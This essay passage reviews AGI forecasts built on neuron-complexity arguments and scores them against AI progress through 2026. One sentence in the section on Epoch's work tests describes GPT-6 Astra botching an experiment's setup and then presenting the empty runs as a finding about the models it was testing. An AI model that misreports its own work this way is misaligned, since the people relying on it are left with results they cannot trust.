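Perez expected this to happen between 2024 and 2037 if it happened at all, with a median of 2029. Otherwise AGI would need fundamental breakthroughs, which he thought equally likely in any year of the century. He gave a 15 percent chance that AGI would come after 2100 or never. The organisers' summary, *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread*, gives 2046 as the median of his whole forecast. The organisers then blended it with another participant's, which moved the median to 2040, and Perez said the new version represented his beliefs better.

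Perez also expected hardware to become an obstacle. He thought developers could make language models 1,000 times as large as GPT-3, OpenAI's new model that year, before communication between chips became a serious problem. Better designs might provide another factor of 100. He said he was mostly deferring to private conversations with Dettmers on these limits, so the two disagreed little about how far computers could improve. But Perez gave existing methods a one-in-four chance of reaching AGI within that range, while Dettmers thought anything that deserved the name AGI lay far outside it.

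The organisers combined all 14 forecasts, weighted by readers' votes, and got a median of 20 June 2047. The most likely date in the combined forecast was in November 2033. Individual medians ranged from June 2030 to after 2100. The organisers warned that people had answered slightly different questions, and in their summary they cited Dettmers's definition as one reason his forecast looked so different. The combined median is therefore best read as a sample of opinion, not a date for any particular kind of AI.

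### Ten steps to 0.4 percent

In 2023 Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at 0.4 percent. They used Open Philanthropy's definition, which Sanders paraphrased as AI that can do nearly all human work at human cost or less. They listed ten things that would have to happen by 2043, estimated the chance of each assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the estimates.

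| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent algorithms for AGI | 60% | 60% |
| AGI learns faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
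| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

The complexity of neurons affects the third step, which has the lowest probability. Paul Christiano, who had advised Carlsmith on the 2020 survey, discussed the estimate with Sanders online. By Christiano's reading, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the brain's useful computation at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, and each signal at a synapse at 1 million to 10 million operations. Carlsmith had allowed 1 to 100 operations per signal. Even Dettmers's formula works out to only 6,250, and it reached a similar total for the brain by assuming that neurons fire far more often than they do.

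A rough calculation shows why such a brain would be expensive to match. If an H100 chip rents for $2.50 an hour, $25 an hour rents ten, with a combined nominal speed of about 10^16 FLOP/s at 16 bits. A machine that needs 10^21 FLOP/s would have to become 100,000 times cheaper to run at that price, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called for an improvement of at least five orders of magnitude. At 10^18 FLOP/s, about what the smallest good model of a cortical cell implies, the machine would have to become only 100 times cheaper. At Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, one chip is enough, so the machine already costs $2.50 an hour.

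If the third step is certain, the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 rises to

0.4% ÷ 0.16 = 2.5%

The fifth step should also become easier, because the world needs fewer chips if each artificial worker uses less computing power. If both steps are certain, the forecast rises to 5.4 percent. The claim about neurons therefore lowers the forecast by a factor of between 6 and 14. Although 5.4 percent is well above the 3 percent that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders already considered unlikely, most people would still call it pessimistic. The pessimism would then come from slow learning, robots and the five possible disruptions, since there is only a 38 percent chance that none of the five derails progress.

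### Christiano's objections

Christiano was most sceptical about the third step. He pointed out that artificial networks with only hundreds of thousands of units already seemed to control robots about as competently as insects control their bodies. If a biological neuron did as much computation as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders supposed, those networks should be much worse than a 302-neuron roundworm. He thought the conventional programs that control walking robots at companies such as Boston Dynamics were an even better comparison. Those robots seemed to move more competently than a small animal, while their programs used roughly one operation for each of the animal's synapses.

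An estimate of 10^21 FLOP/s for a brain with 10^11 neurons implies 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron. A fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, would then do 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, more than an H100's nominal 16-bit throughput. Insects also find food and mates, among other things, so a robot that walks as well as an insect has not matched its whole brain. Still, it would be strange if an insect's brain needed a million times as much computation as the robot just to walk.

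Christiano made the same argument about vision. On this estimate, replicating the human visual cortex should take millions of times more computing power than anyone had ever used, yet computers matched people on a range of measurable visual tasks. He also said the estimate made GPT-3 equivalent to a brain of about 1,000 neurons. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and does about 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP for each token (a word or part of a word). At 30 tokens a second, that is about 10^13 FLOP/s. At 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, this equals about 1,000 neurons, roughly the total in three roundworms.

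Sanders replied, "We do not believe this." He and Allyn-Feuer did not think that an AI had to simulate neurons precisely, and they agreed that AI was already far better than people at some tasks and would overtake them at more. They expected the earliest AGIs to be expensive and uneven. Sanders did not respond to the point about insects. Christiano withdrew the comparison with GPT-3 as unfair but asked why the reasoning should work in only one direction. He argued that if the size of the human brain shows that an AI needs an enormous model to do a person's job, it should also show that an AI needs one to see, which experience had already disproved.

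He wanted to know where the estimate came from. As he understood it, they had taken the computation needed to run a fairly precise model of a neuron and added an argument that neurons would not contain so many proteins unless the proteins did useful computation. He found this unconvincing, since a synapse has many jobs besides computing. He thought the view, which drove so much of the forecast, had about even odds of being right, even before considering the success of machine learning.

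Christiano also raised Landauer's limit, as Bruere had with Dettmers. If each operation erases 16 bits, 10^20 operations a second use at least 5 watts, a large part of the brain's power. Sanders, who had studied the limit for a physics PhD, answered that a multiplication doesn't have to erase 16 bits. A computer that replaces the numbers A and B with A and A × B can still recover B by dividing. This weakens the objection but isn't evidence that the brain computes this way.

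Their other main disagreement was about multiplying the probabilities of the steps. Christiano compared it to estimating the chance that the sum of five random numbers will be above average by requiring all five to be above average. That gives 1 in 32, but the right answer is 1 in 2 because a high number can make up for a low one. Similarly, better algorithms can make up for expensive chips, and better software can get more out of clumsy robots. Sanders answered that each probability already assumed success in the earlier steps. This accounts for correlation between the steps, but doesn't address Christiano's point that failing at one step might make AGI harder without making it impossible.

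Sanders had a stronger case on robots. He noted that many people would be happy to operate a robot remotely for $1 an hour, yet hardly anyone employs them to do so. Since those people have human-level intelligence, he inferred that the robots' bodies were not good enough for most human jobs. If AGI is defined as AI that can do nearly all work, inadequate robots could delay it however little computation a neuron does. Sanders said that he and Allyn-Feuer would have given higher odds for a looser definition, such as AI as smart as humans. Christiano thought AI would automate research and development first, which would then speed up everything else, including robots. Sanders agreed that this was probably their biggest disagreement.

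### High estimates as one tail of a distribution

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had used high brain-compute estimates differently in a 2020 draft report on "biological anchors". Cotra forecast when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Cotra multiplied Carlsmith's central figure by ten, in case human designs were less efficient than evolution's, which gave a best guess of 10^16 FLOP/s for running the AI. Cotra spread the probability over several orders of magnitude on either side, treating a figure like 10^21 as possible but unlikely.

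The brain figure matters more in this model than in Dettmers's 2015 calculation because a larger network also needs more training examples. Cotra assumed that the number of examples grows as the size of the network to the power of 0.8, so total training computation grows as the size to the power of 1.8. A thousandfold increase in the brain figure therefore multiplies the computation needed for training by about 250,000.

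Even so, a small chance of a very high figure hardly moves the median. Suppose a forecaster's uncertainty around 10^16 follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, and critics persuade the forecaster to add a 10 percent chance that the true figure is above 10^21. The new median is the 56th percentile of the old curve, about twice the old median, which makes training about three times as expensive. Cotra assumed that the price of computing halves every two and a half years and that better algorithms cut the requirement at about the same pace, so the change adds about two years. If the forecaster instead moves the best guess from 10^16 to 10^21, training becomes a billion times as expensive, which adds about 37 years at the same rates.

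Cotra also gave a 10 percent weight to the possibility that training would take as much computation as all of animal evolution, about 10^41 FLOP. The overall median was still about 2050, with plausible alternatives of 2040 under more aggressive assumptions and 2080 under more conservative ones. In 2022 Cotra revised the median to 2040.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also used a range, but theirs was narrower and centered on a much higher figure. Christiano put its standard deviation at about one order of magnitude. Carlsmith's central estimate would then be five or six standard deviations below theirs, so they were treating it as practically impossible. The available evidence about neurons did not justify that much confidence in either a high or a low estimate.

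### Dettmers in December 2025

Dettmers (2026), in *My Journey Towards Coding Agents*, describes switching his research in August 2024 from quantization, which means storing a network's weights with fewer bits, to coding agents, AI programs that read and edit software on their own. He was known for his work on quantization but thought it was reaching diminishing returns.

His case against AGI had changed too. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, a post from December 2025, he no longer mentions dendrites, synapses or 10^21 operations per second. The only biological argument he keeps is the one from energy. He repeats that diet limits the number of neurons an animal can support, and adds that human brains can't grow any larger because a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to support two larger brains. He then says digital computers are close to limits of their own.

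The limits Dettmers describes concern memory more than arithmetic. Smaller transistors make calculations cheaper, but a chip also has to move data to where it calculates, and larger memories are slower because the data have further to travel. Most of a modern chip's area is therefore memory. Dettmers claims that graphics chips stopped improving in performance per cost around 2018, and that all gains since then have come from features that can be added only once, such as faster memory and arithmetic with 16, then 8, then 4 bits. He thinks these have run out. Epoch AI's figures show performance per dollar still rising quickly, though he could attribute some of that to the same features.

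Dettmers combined this with a rule that steady progress takes exponentially growing resources. If every tenfold increase in computing power brings the same improvement, three improvements take a thousandfold increase. While chips were getting exponentially better, developers could make each increase without spending much more. If chips stop getting better, each improvement costs ten times as much as the last. He concluded that there were "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left".

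Even if he is right about the chips, his argument now lacks an estimate of how much computing power AGI needs. His 2015 post used a figure for the brain, which was a bad estimate but gave him a target. Without a target, he can't show that a limit on computing power would prevent AGI.

He also undermines his premise from 2020 that intelligence is all about computing power. In the December post, he says that small Chinese companies have shown they can match the best models without many resources, and might build the best one if they find ideas beyond scale. His own work supports this. In 2024 he took a model with eight billion parameters that could fix almost none of the software bugs in SWE-bench, a standard test. It often got function names slightly wrong, so he let it find the nearest match, and it solved 7 percent. Making sure that it closed its commands properly raised this to 14 percent,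 and further changes raised it to 24 percent, about level with the much larger GPT-4o, all with the same model and chips. Dettmers would say that such gains fill gaps and soon run out, but he doesn't measure how many gaps are left.

The argument now depends heavily on the definition of AGI. Dettmers requires it to do everything humans can do, including physical work, and complains that people in the San Francisco Bay Area leave this out. He thinks robots will have little impact because data from the physical world cost too much to collect. He also argues that most of the unsolved tasks aren't worth automating. Factories already have specialised machines, nobody has much to gain from a robot that sews sleeves onto T-shirts, and he can unload his own dishwasher in two minutes. The cost of data is a reason to expect slow progress, but a task not being worth automating doesn't show that nobody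 will ever be able to build a robot to do it.

Several of his predictions have dates, unlike the claim that AGI will never happen. He expected one or two more years of scaling, which would end between December 2026 and December 2027. He also expected improvements in how companies connect chips within a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027. He will have been wrong about scaling if more computing power still makes models substantially better in 2028, and wrong about chips if new generations keep offering much more performance for the money.

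### "More than 90%" of code and text

On 13 January 2026, five weeks after saying that AGI would not happen, Dettmers advised readers that agents should write more than 90 percent of their code and text, and that anyone who didn't use them this way would be left behind. He had spent eight months trying to automate his own work as a professor. He could produce a four-page grant proposal in about an hour and a half, and he used agents to sort through disagreements between reviewers of conference papers. He also said that an AI model had produced more than 95 percent of the text of *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. He dictated his thoughts, agents turned the transcript into a post in his style, and he edited the result.

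He spent more than 100 hours building a system to handle his email, but when he timed himself, he found that he was faster with Gmail. An agent could sort messages and draft replies, but he still had to read and correct the drafts. He concluded that people should measure how long each step of a task takes before they automate it.

The two posts don't directly contradict each other, since a tool can write most of a person's text without being able to do everything that person does. Dettmers thinks people will still have to direct the agents. He argues that even if agents could do everything, they could not do it all at once, because computing power is limited, so someone must choose what they work on. But that would also be true of AI that fully met his definition of AGI, so it is no reason to think such AI won't arrive.

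## How the forecasts compare with events since 2018

Most of the dates in these forecasts are still in the future, so nobody can yet check whether a singularity will happen by 2045 or whether human-level AI is centuries away. Loeb complained that people who predict a singularity usually put it so far off that they expect to be dead or retired by then. Many of the people who predict that it won't come can also expect to be dead or retired before their forecasts can be checked. But most of them also said or clearly implied something about the years up to 2026, so we can partly score their forecasts.

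### Scoring rules and verdicts

Each prediction gets one of four verdicts. It is borne out if events up to December 2026 match it, contradicted if they conflict with it, not yet due if its deadline hasn't passed, and untestable if no observation could settle it. A forecast of "never" has no deadline, so waiting can't confirm it. It counts as not yet due unless a single success contradicts it.

This section judges each forecast by the forecaster's own definition. Linden wrote about copying brains, so progress in chatbots doesn't count against his forecast. Each part of a forecast gets its own verdict, because someone can be wrong about the next ten years and right about the century. Dettmers (2015) called a singularity unlikely this century, which can't be fully checked until 2100, but his dates for the speed of computers are much easier to check.

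| Forecaster and date | Claim | Definition used | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horgan, 2008 | No uploading until scientists decipher the neural code | Copying a mind into a computer | Borne out so far |
| Linden, July 2011 | Uploading by the 2020s or 2030s is too optimistic | Scanning a brain and running the copy | Borne out so far |
| Allen and Greaves, October 2011 | No singularity by 2045 | Runaway advance after machines exceed people | Not yet due |
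| Allen and Greaves, October 2011 | Complexity will keep progress in AI slow | Software with human-like breadth | Contradicted |
| Shermer, January 2012 | Human-level AI is "centuries away" | Matching the human mind, apparently with self-awareness | Not yet due |
| Nicolelis, 2013 | No computer can reproduce the brain | Reproducing the brain's own processes | Untestable |
| Nicolelis, 2015 | Computers' writing will lack metaphor, second meanings and irony | Text that a computer composes | Contradicted |
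| Loeb, June 2015 | Nobody can date real machine intelligence | "Something resembling" human intelligence | Untestable |
| Loeb, June 2015 | Simple networks will probably make whole professions obsolete | Networks of "1950s style neurons" | Not yet due |
| Dettmers, July 2015 | Computers reach 10^21 FLOP/s in 2037 at the earliest | Speed on the HPCG benchmark | Not yet due on HPCG, contradicted for AI hardware |
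| Dettmers, July 2015 | No singularity this century | Machines with the brain's computing power | Not yet due |
| Dettmers, August 2020 | Models will soon stop improving much | Limits of ordinary computers | Contradicted |
| Dettmers, August 2020 | AGI is impossible on ordinary computers | No "silly" mistakes | Not yet due |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023 | 0.4 percent chance by 2043 | Nearly all human work, at human cost or less | Not yet due |
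| Dettmers, December 2025 | One or two more years of scaling, and no AGI | Everything people can do, including physical work | Not yet due |

The contradicted predictions all underestimated what computers would soon do. The two that have held up are both about copying brains.

The verdict on Allen and Greaves is the most disputable, because they gave no date before 2045. But a reader who accepted their complexity brake in 2011 would have expected the programs of 2026 to be better than Watson at particular jobs but unable to do much else. Dettmers was more explicit in 2020, the year GPT-3 came out, writing that models would soon "not improve much further".

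### From GPT-2 to the Riemann hypothesis

OpenAI released GPT-2 in February 2019. It could continue a news story for a few paragraphs before becoming incoherent, and it was poor at arithmetic.

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI, has measured the length of tasks that models released since 2019 can complete. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, run AI models on the same tasks, and fit a curve that relates each model's chance of success to the time a person needs. A model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), who introduced the measure, found that GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of around two seconds, and that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since then.

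In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a newer and harder set of tasks, and estimates that it now doubles about every 3.6 months.

The exact horizons depend on uncertain estimates of how long people take to complete the tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in these estimates as large as the differences between individuals would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the reanalysis.

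Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, raised a different problem: across 228 tasks, those that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as those that take half an hour. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This makes some of the earlier growth look less impressive, but it doesn't explain the growth since March 2025, which has all been above half an hour.

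Progress in mathematics has been even faster. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems run by Epoch AI, and when its top level, Tier 4, came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed that mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's maintainers certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

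These results contradict a broad form of the matching assumption. No company publishes how much computation one copy of a leading model uses, but a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips is a generous allowance. The rack's nominal speed at 16 bits is about 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s, roughly 6,000 times below Dettmers's figure of 10^21 FLOP/s for the brain, and one rack normally serves many users at once. A machine can therefore match skilled people in a large range of intellectual work without the computing power Dettmers attributes to the brain. A sceptic can still reply that the remaining work needs that much.

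### Work without an answer key

Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, the two fields where checking is easiest, and warned that the speed-up might not extend to other fields.

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported that the two leading models met 65 percent of the standards the organisation expects of an employee. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to answer that 22 percent of the runs produced nothing, then presented these failures as a finding about the models. Hong and colleagues had already dropped basic chart-making from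 the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time and staff had started delegating it to AI.

Three weeks later the test covered newer models. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

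METR saw much the same when it added tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models asked to design new tests for AI produced nothing that METR's staff considered useful. They were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But within a year, newer models had improved at designing tests, from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

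The writer Ramez Naam thinks that charts like METR's give a misleading picture of ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation of the METR chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time, the extrapolation gave a horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026. The internal estimates were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, so the extrapolation was 133 and 177 times as long. The comparison is rough, because the extrapolation starts from a general index of benchmark scores and some tasks that staff give a model may be impossible. But these problems would have to be very large to account for the gap.

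This is good evidence that human-level AI has not arrived. It is much weaker evidence for the neuron complexity argument, because the difficulty of rewarding good judgement in training explains the pattern at least as well as a shortage of computing power does. When a model can prove theorems but misreads its own experiment, a shortage of computing power alone doesn't seem to explain the failure.

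### Silly mistakes and eyesight

In 2020 Dettmers said that AGI must not make "silly" mistakes. The benchmark in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing that standard. It has 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers kept a question only if it was simple, anyone could relate to it, and it would be shocking for a leading AI to fail it.

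The five best models got 96 to 98 percent of the questions right on a single try. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the average for those five models fell to 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across variants and repeated attempts. Independent errors would produce a drop of about this size, since a model that is right 97 percent of the time would answer four questions in a row correctly only 89 percent of the time (0.97^4).

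So AGI, as Dettmers defines it, has not arrived. But Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one of five models from spring 2026 had failed, which makes AI look worse than a random selection of easy questions would. The weaknesses are also smaller in better models. The best model scored 92.4 percent on the consistency measure, while the worst of the 12 models in their main comparison scored 18.6 percent. If a physical limit on computers caused the silly mistakes, there should be some sign that the best models have stopped improving.

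Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, which gives some support to another of Dettmers's claims. In 2015 he argued that computers had learned to name things in pictures without understanding what they saw. Several other benchmarks suggest that this is still partly true:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| VisFactor | Psychologists' tests of human visual ability | Best of 39 models scored 55.9 percent |
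| ActiveVision | Counting and tracing that need repeated looks at an image | Best of six models scored 10.6 percent, people 96.1 |
| HumanSightBench | 21 separate perceptual abilities | Eight models all failed the same 16 percent of items |

*Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025), which introduced VisFactor, attributes much of the models' success to recognising concepts rather than processing the image itself, which is close to Dettmers's complaint. The ActiveVision result comes from *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), in which GPT-5.5 scored zero on 11 of 17 kinds of task. Only three people took the test, but each scored at least 94 percent. The VisFactor and ActiveVision results predate GPT-6, as does the figure in the last row, from *HumanSightBench* (2026). Its researchers later added GPT-6 Astra, which took first place outright in 11 of the 21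 abilities.

Dettmers's own examples, such as the friend on the station platform, were about inference. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) includes questions of this kind. One shows horses pulling ploughs and asks whether the chains are bearing the load. Another shows people around a parked aircraft and asks whether they are visitors or crew, which can be inferred from the open access panels. Three leading models got both wrong on all three attempts. Elorian picked these examples because models fail them, so they show that the gap exists but give little indication of its size.

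Dettmers's argument from evolution also gives a reason to expect models to have trouble with vision. Animals have been seeing for hundreds of millions of years, and nobody did mathematics until very recently, so natural selection has had far longer to make vision efficient. Moravec similarly noted in the 1980s that intelligence tests were easier for computers than the perception and movement of a one-year-old. In *Humanity's First Exam*, more thinking time also helped models much less on pictures than on text. But that thinking happens mostly in words, so the result doesn't show whether spending more computation on the image would help.

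### Robots

The strictest definitions of human-level AI include physical work, where the sceptics have a better record. Driverless taxis were already carrying paying passengers in several American cities before 2026, but they do only one job, on mapped roads, and household robots are much less capable.

In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 humanoid robot for the home, and planned to have human operators guide it remotely through chores it had not learned. When Joanna Stern tried a prototype for the Wall Street Journal, a person controlled it throughout, and it took five minutes to put three things in a dishwasher. This slow performance is consistent with what Dettmers expected.

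A human brain already controlled the robot in the test, so a lack of computing power can't explain why it was slow, much as Sanders had argued in 2023. Poor hands, limited senses and the cost of collecting data can delay physical work for years, regardless of how complex neurons are.

### Where the sceptics deserve credit

Linden and Horgan were right that uploading was not close, since researchers can't yet fully emulate even a worm. Loeb deserves more credit than he usually gets, because in 2015 he separated two questions that most people on both sides treated as one, whether engineers would match the biology and whether they would need to in order to change the economy. He compared the likely effect of simple artificial neurons on some professions to the aeroplane's effect on the ocean liner. Current models still use units of roughly that kind. No whole profession has disappeared yet,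 but liners also took years to go, so it is too early to judge his prediction.

### What counts as human-level AI

People who agree on the events described so far could still disagree about whether human-level AI exists, because they may define it differently. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the business professor Ethan Mollick called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", in November 2026. "Jagged" means that the model is far better than people at some things and worse at others that look easier. One can reasonably argue that AGI has already arrived for work done in text under the looser definition that Dettmers considered in 2020, which allows stupid mistakes. It hasn't arrived under the definition he preferred, and it is further away still under the one he used in 2025, which includes physical work.

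The heads of AI laboratories also choose how to define AGI. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years, or by about 2029, according to *'It's Soon'*, an October 2026 article in The Free Press Journal. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His proposed test, which very few people would pass, is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can come up with general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915.

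Shane Legg, who co-founded the company with Hassabis, uses a lower bar called "minimal AGI", meaning an AI that can do the sorts of cognitive things people can typically do. On 25 November he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50 percent, with a provisional estimate of 65 percent, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Neither man's definition requires a robot. Both could be right by their own standards without contradicting Dettmers, Allyn-Feuer or Sanders. Hassabis and Legg also run a company that gains from optimism about AI.

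### Scoring one forecast with numbers

Probabilities are easier to score than phrases like "a very long time coming". A common method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a sceptic gives human-level AI by 2030 a 1 percent chance and someone else gives it 30 percent. If it arrives by then, the sceptic scores about 0.98 and the other forecaster 0.49. If it doesn't, they score 0.0001 and 0.09.

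| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | (0.01 − 1)² = 0.9801 | (0.01 − 0)² = 0.0001 |
| 30 percent | (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49 | (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09 |

The sceptic's forecast of 1 percent scores better than the forecast of 30 percent by about 0.09 if the event doesn't happen, and worse by about 0.49 if it does. On average, it scores better only if the real chance is below 15.5 percent, halfway between the two forecasts.

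How much an onlooker's opinion changes would also depend on the result. If human-level AI arrives by 2030, the forecaster who said 30 percent will have given that outcome 30 times the probability the sceptic did. If it doesn't, the sceptic will have given that outcome only 1.4 times the probability the other forecaster did (0.99 ÷ 0.70). That would be weak evidence for the sceptic, since both thought it the likelier result. Both also have to accept the same definition of human-level AI before anyone can score their forecasts. For the same events, the sceptic might score 0.9801 under Legg's definition and 0.0001 under Dettmers's.

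Of the forecasters in the table of verdicts, only Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a probability and a deadline precise enough to score this way.

### Forecasts that did not use neurons

The late forecasts look less unusual when compared with AI researchers' predictions at the time. Katja Grace of AI Impacts and several colleagues have surveyed people who publish at the main machine-learning conferences. They asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when every occupation would be fully automatable. For each question, the table gives the year by which the combined answers put the chance at 50 percent.

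| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The researchers' dates for tasks and for occupations are about 70 years apart or more, though they should be close because an occupation is made up of tasks. The change of wording moved their answer more than twice as far as a thousandfold error in Dettmers's estimate of the brain's computing power would move his forecast, even at his slowest growth rate.

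The 2016 survey also asked about particular skills, so its predictions are easier to check than the neuron-based forecasts. Respondents expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, and ChatGPT was writing them by the end of 2022. They expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, around 2050. So experts with no particular theory of neurons underestimated progress in mathematics by decades.

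In 2016, the surveyed researchers gave a 10 percent chance that machines would do every task better than people within nine years. Between the last two surveys, the date by which researchers expected machines to reach that level moved 13 years earlier. But in a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76 percent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

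People who extrapolated from AI's own performance have done better over short periods. In 2020, Perez's median forecast for a language model with human-level language ability was early 2023, two and a half years away. GPT-4 came out in March 2023. In January 2026, Cotra used METR's trend to forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March this already felt much too low, because one new model had reached about 12 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the original forecast, though it comes from a different set of tasks.

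Kurzweil's date of 2029 has not arrived yet, but it looks much more plausible now than when Dettmers dismissed it in 2015. Kurzweil has a bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, to be settled by judges who interview a computer and several people by text for two hours each. In a far easier test, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found in 2025 that people took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 percent of five-minute conversations. Kurzweil expected the software to come from studying the brain, so if he wins, it will be partly by luck.

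Faith in detailed models of neurons has also led people to predict early dates. Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who ran the Blue Brain project, said of building a human brain at the TED conference in July 2009 that "we can do it within 10 years". He knew how complicated neurons were and thought a supercomputer could simulate them. In 2015 his team published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex, while the human brain has nearly three million times as many. Nobody had built anything close to a human brain by 2019, so events have contradicted Markram's forecast more clearly than any of the sceptics' forecasts.

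### Whether the neuron argument did worse

The neuron argument seems to have done somewhat worse than ordinary expert opinion. Both groups underestimated AI progress after 2018. But the surveyed researchers gave AI an even chance of being able to do all tasks by around 2060, and some chance of getting there much sooner, while Shermer wrote that it would take centuries and Dettmers that it would never happen. The researchers also revised their dates when language models improved. Nicolelis kept his view, and Dettmers kept his conclusion after he stopped using neurons to argue for it.

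This comparison is weak evidence. The table of verdicts covers eight forecasters or pairs of forecasters, and Dettmers alone accounts for five of its 15 rows. They were included because they wrote something memorable that linked complex neurons to a late date for AI or to its impossibility. That selection would exclude a neuroscientist who was just as impressed by dendrites but expected AI soon, or one who never published a forecast. The surveys average hundreds of answers, so they look more moderate than a few outspoken individuals. A fairer test would compare the forecasts of everyone who held a view about neurons in, say, 2015 with those of similar people who didn't, but nobody recorded those forecasts at the time.

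Most of the contradicted forecasts also failed for the same reason, which is that large networks trained on huge amounts of data worked better than almost anyone expected. If they hadn't, the same forecasters would now look prudent. These failures are therefore weaker evidence against the theory behind the forecasts than the same number of independent failures would be.

Some versions of the argument state a general rule, that machines could not do demanding intellectual work until they matched the brain's computing power, or until scientists understood the brain. One clear counterexample is enough to refute such a rule, and there are now many. But a sample of eight forecasters is too small to show how far the argument should delay a forecast for the work machines can't yet do.
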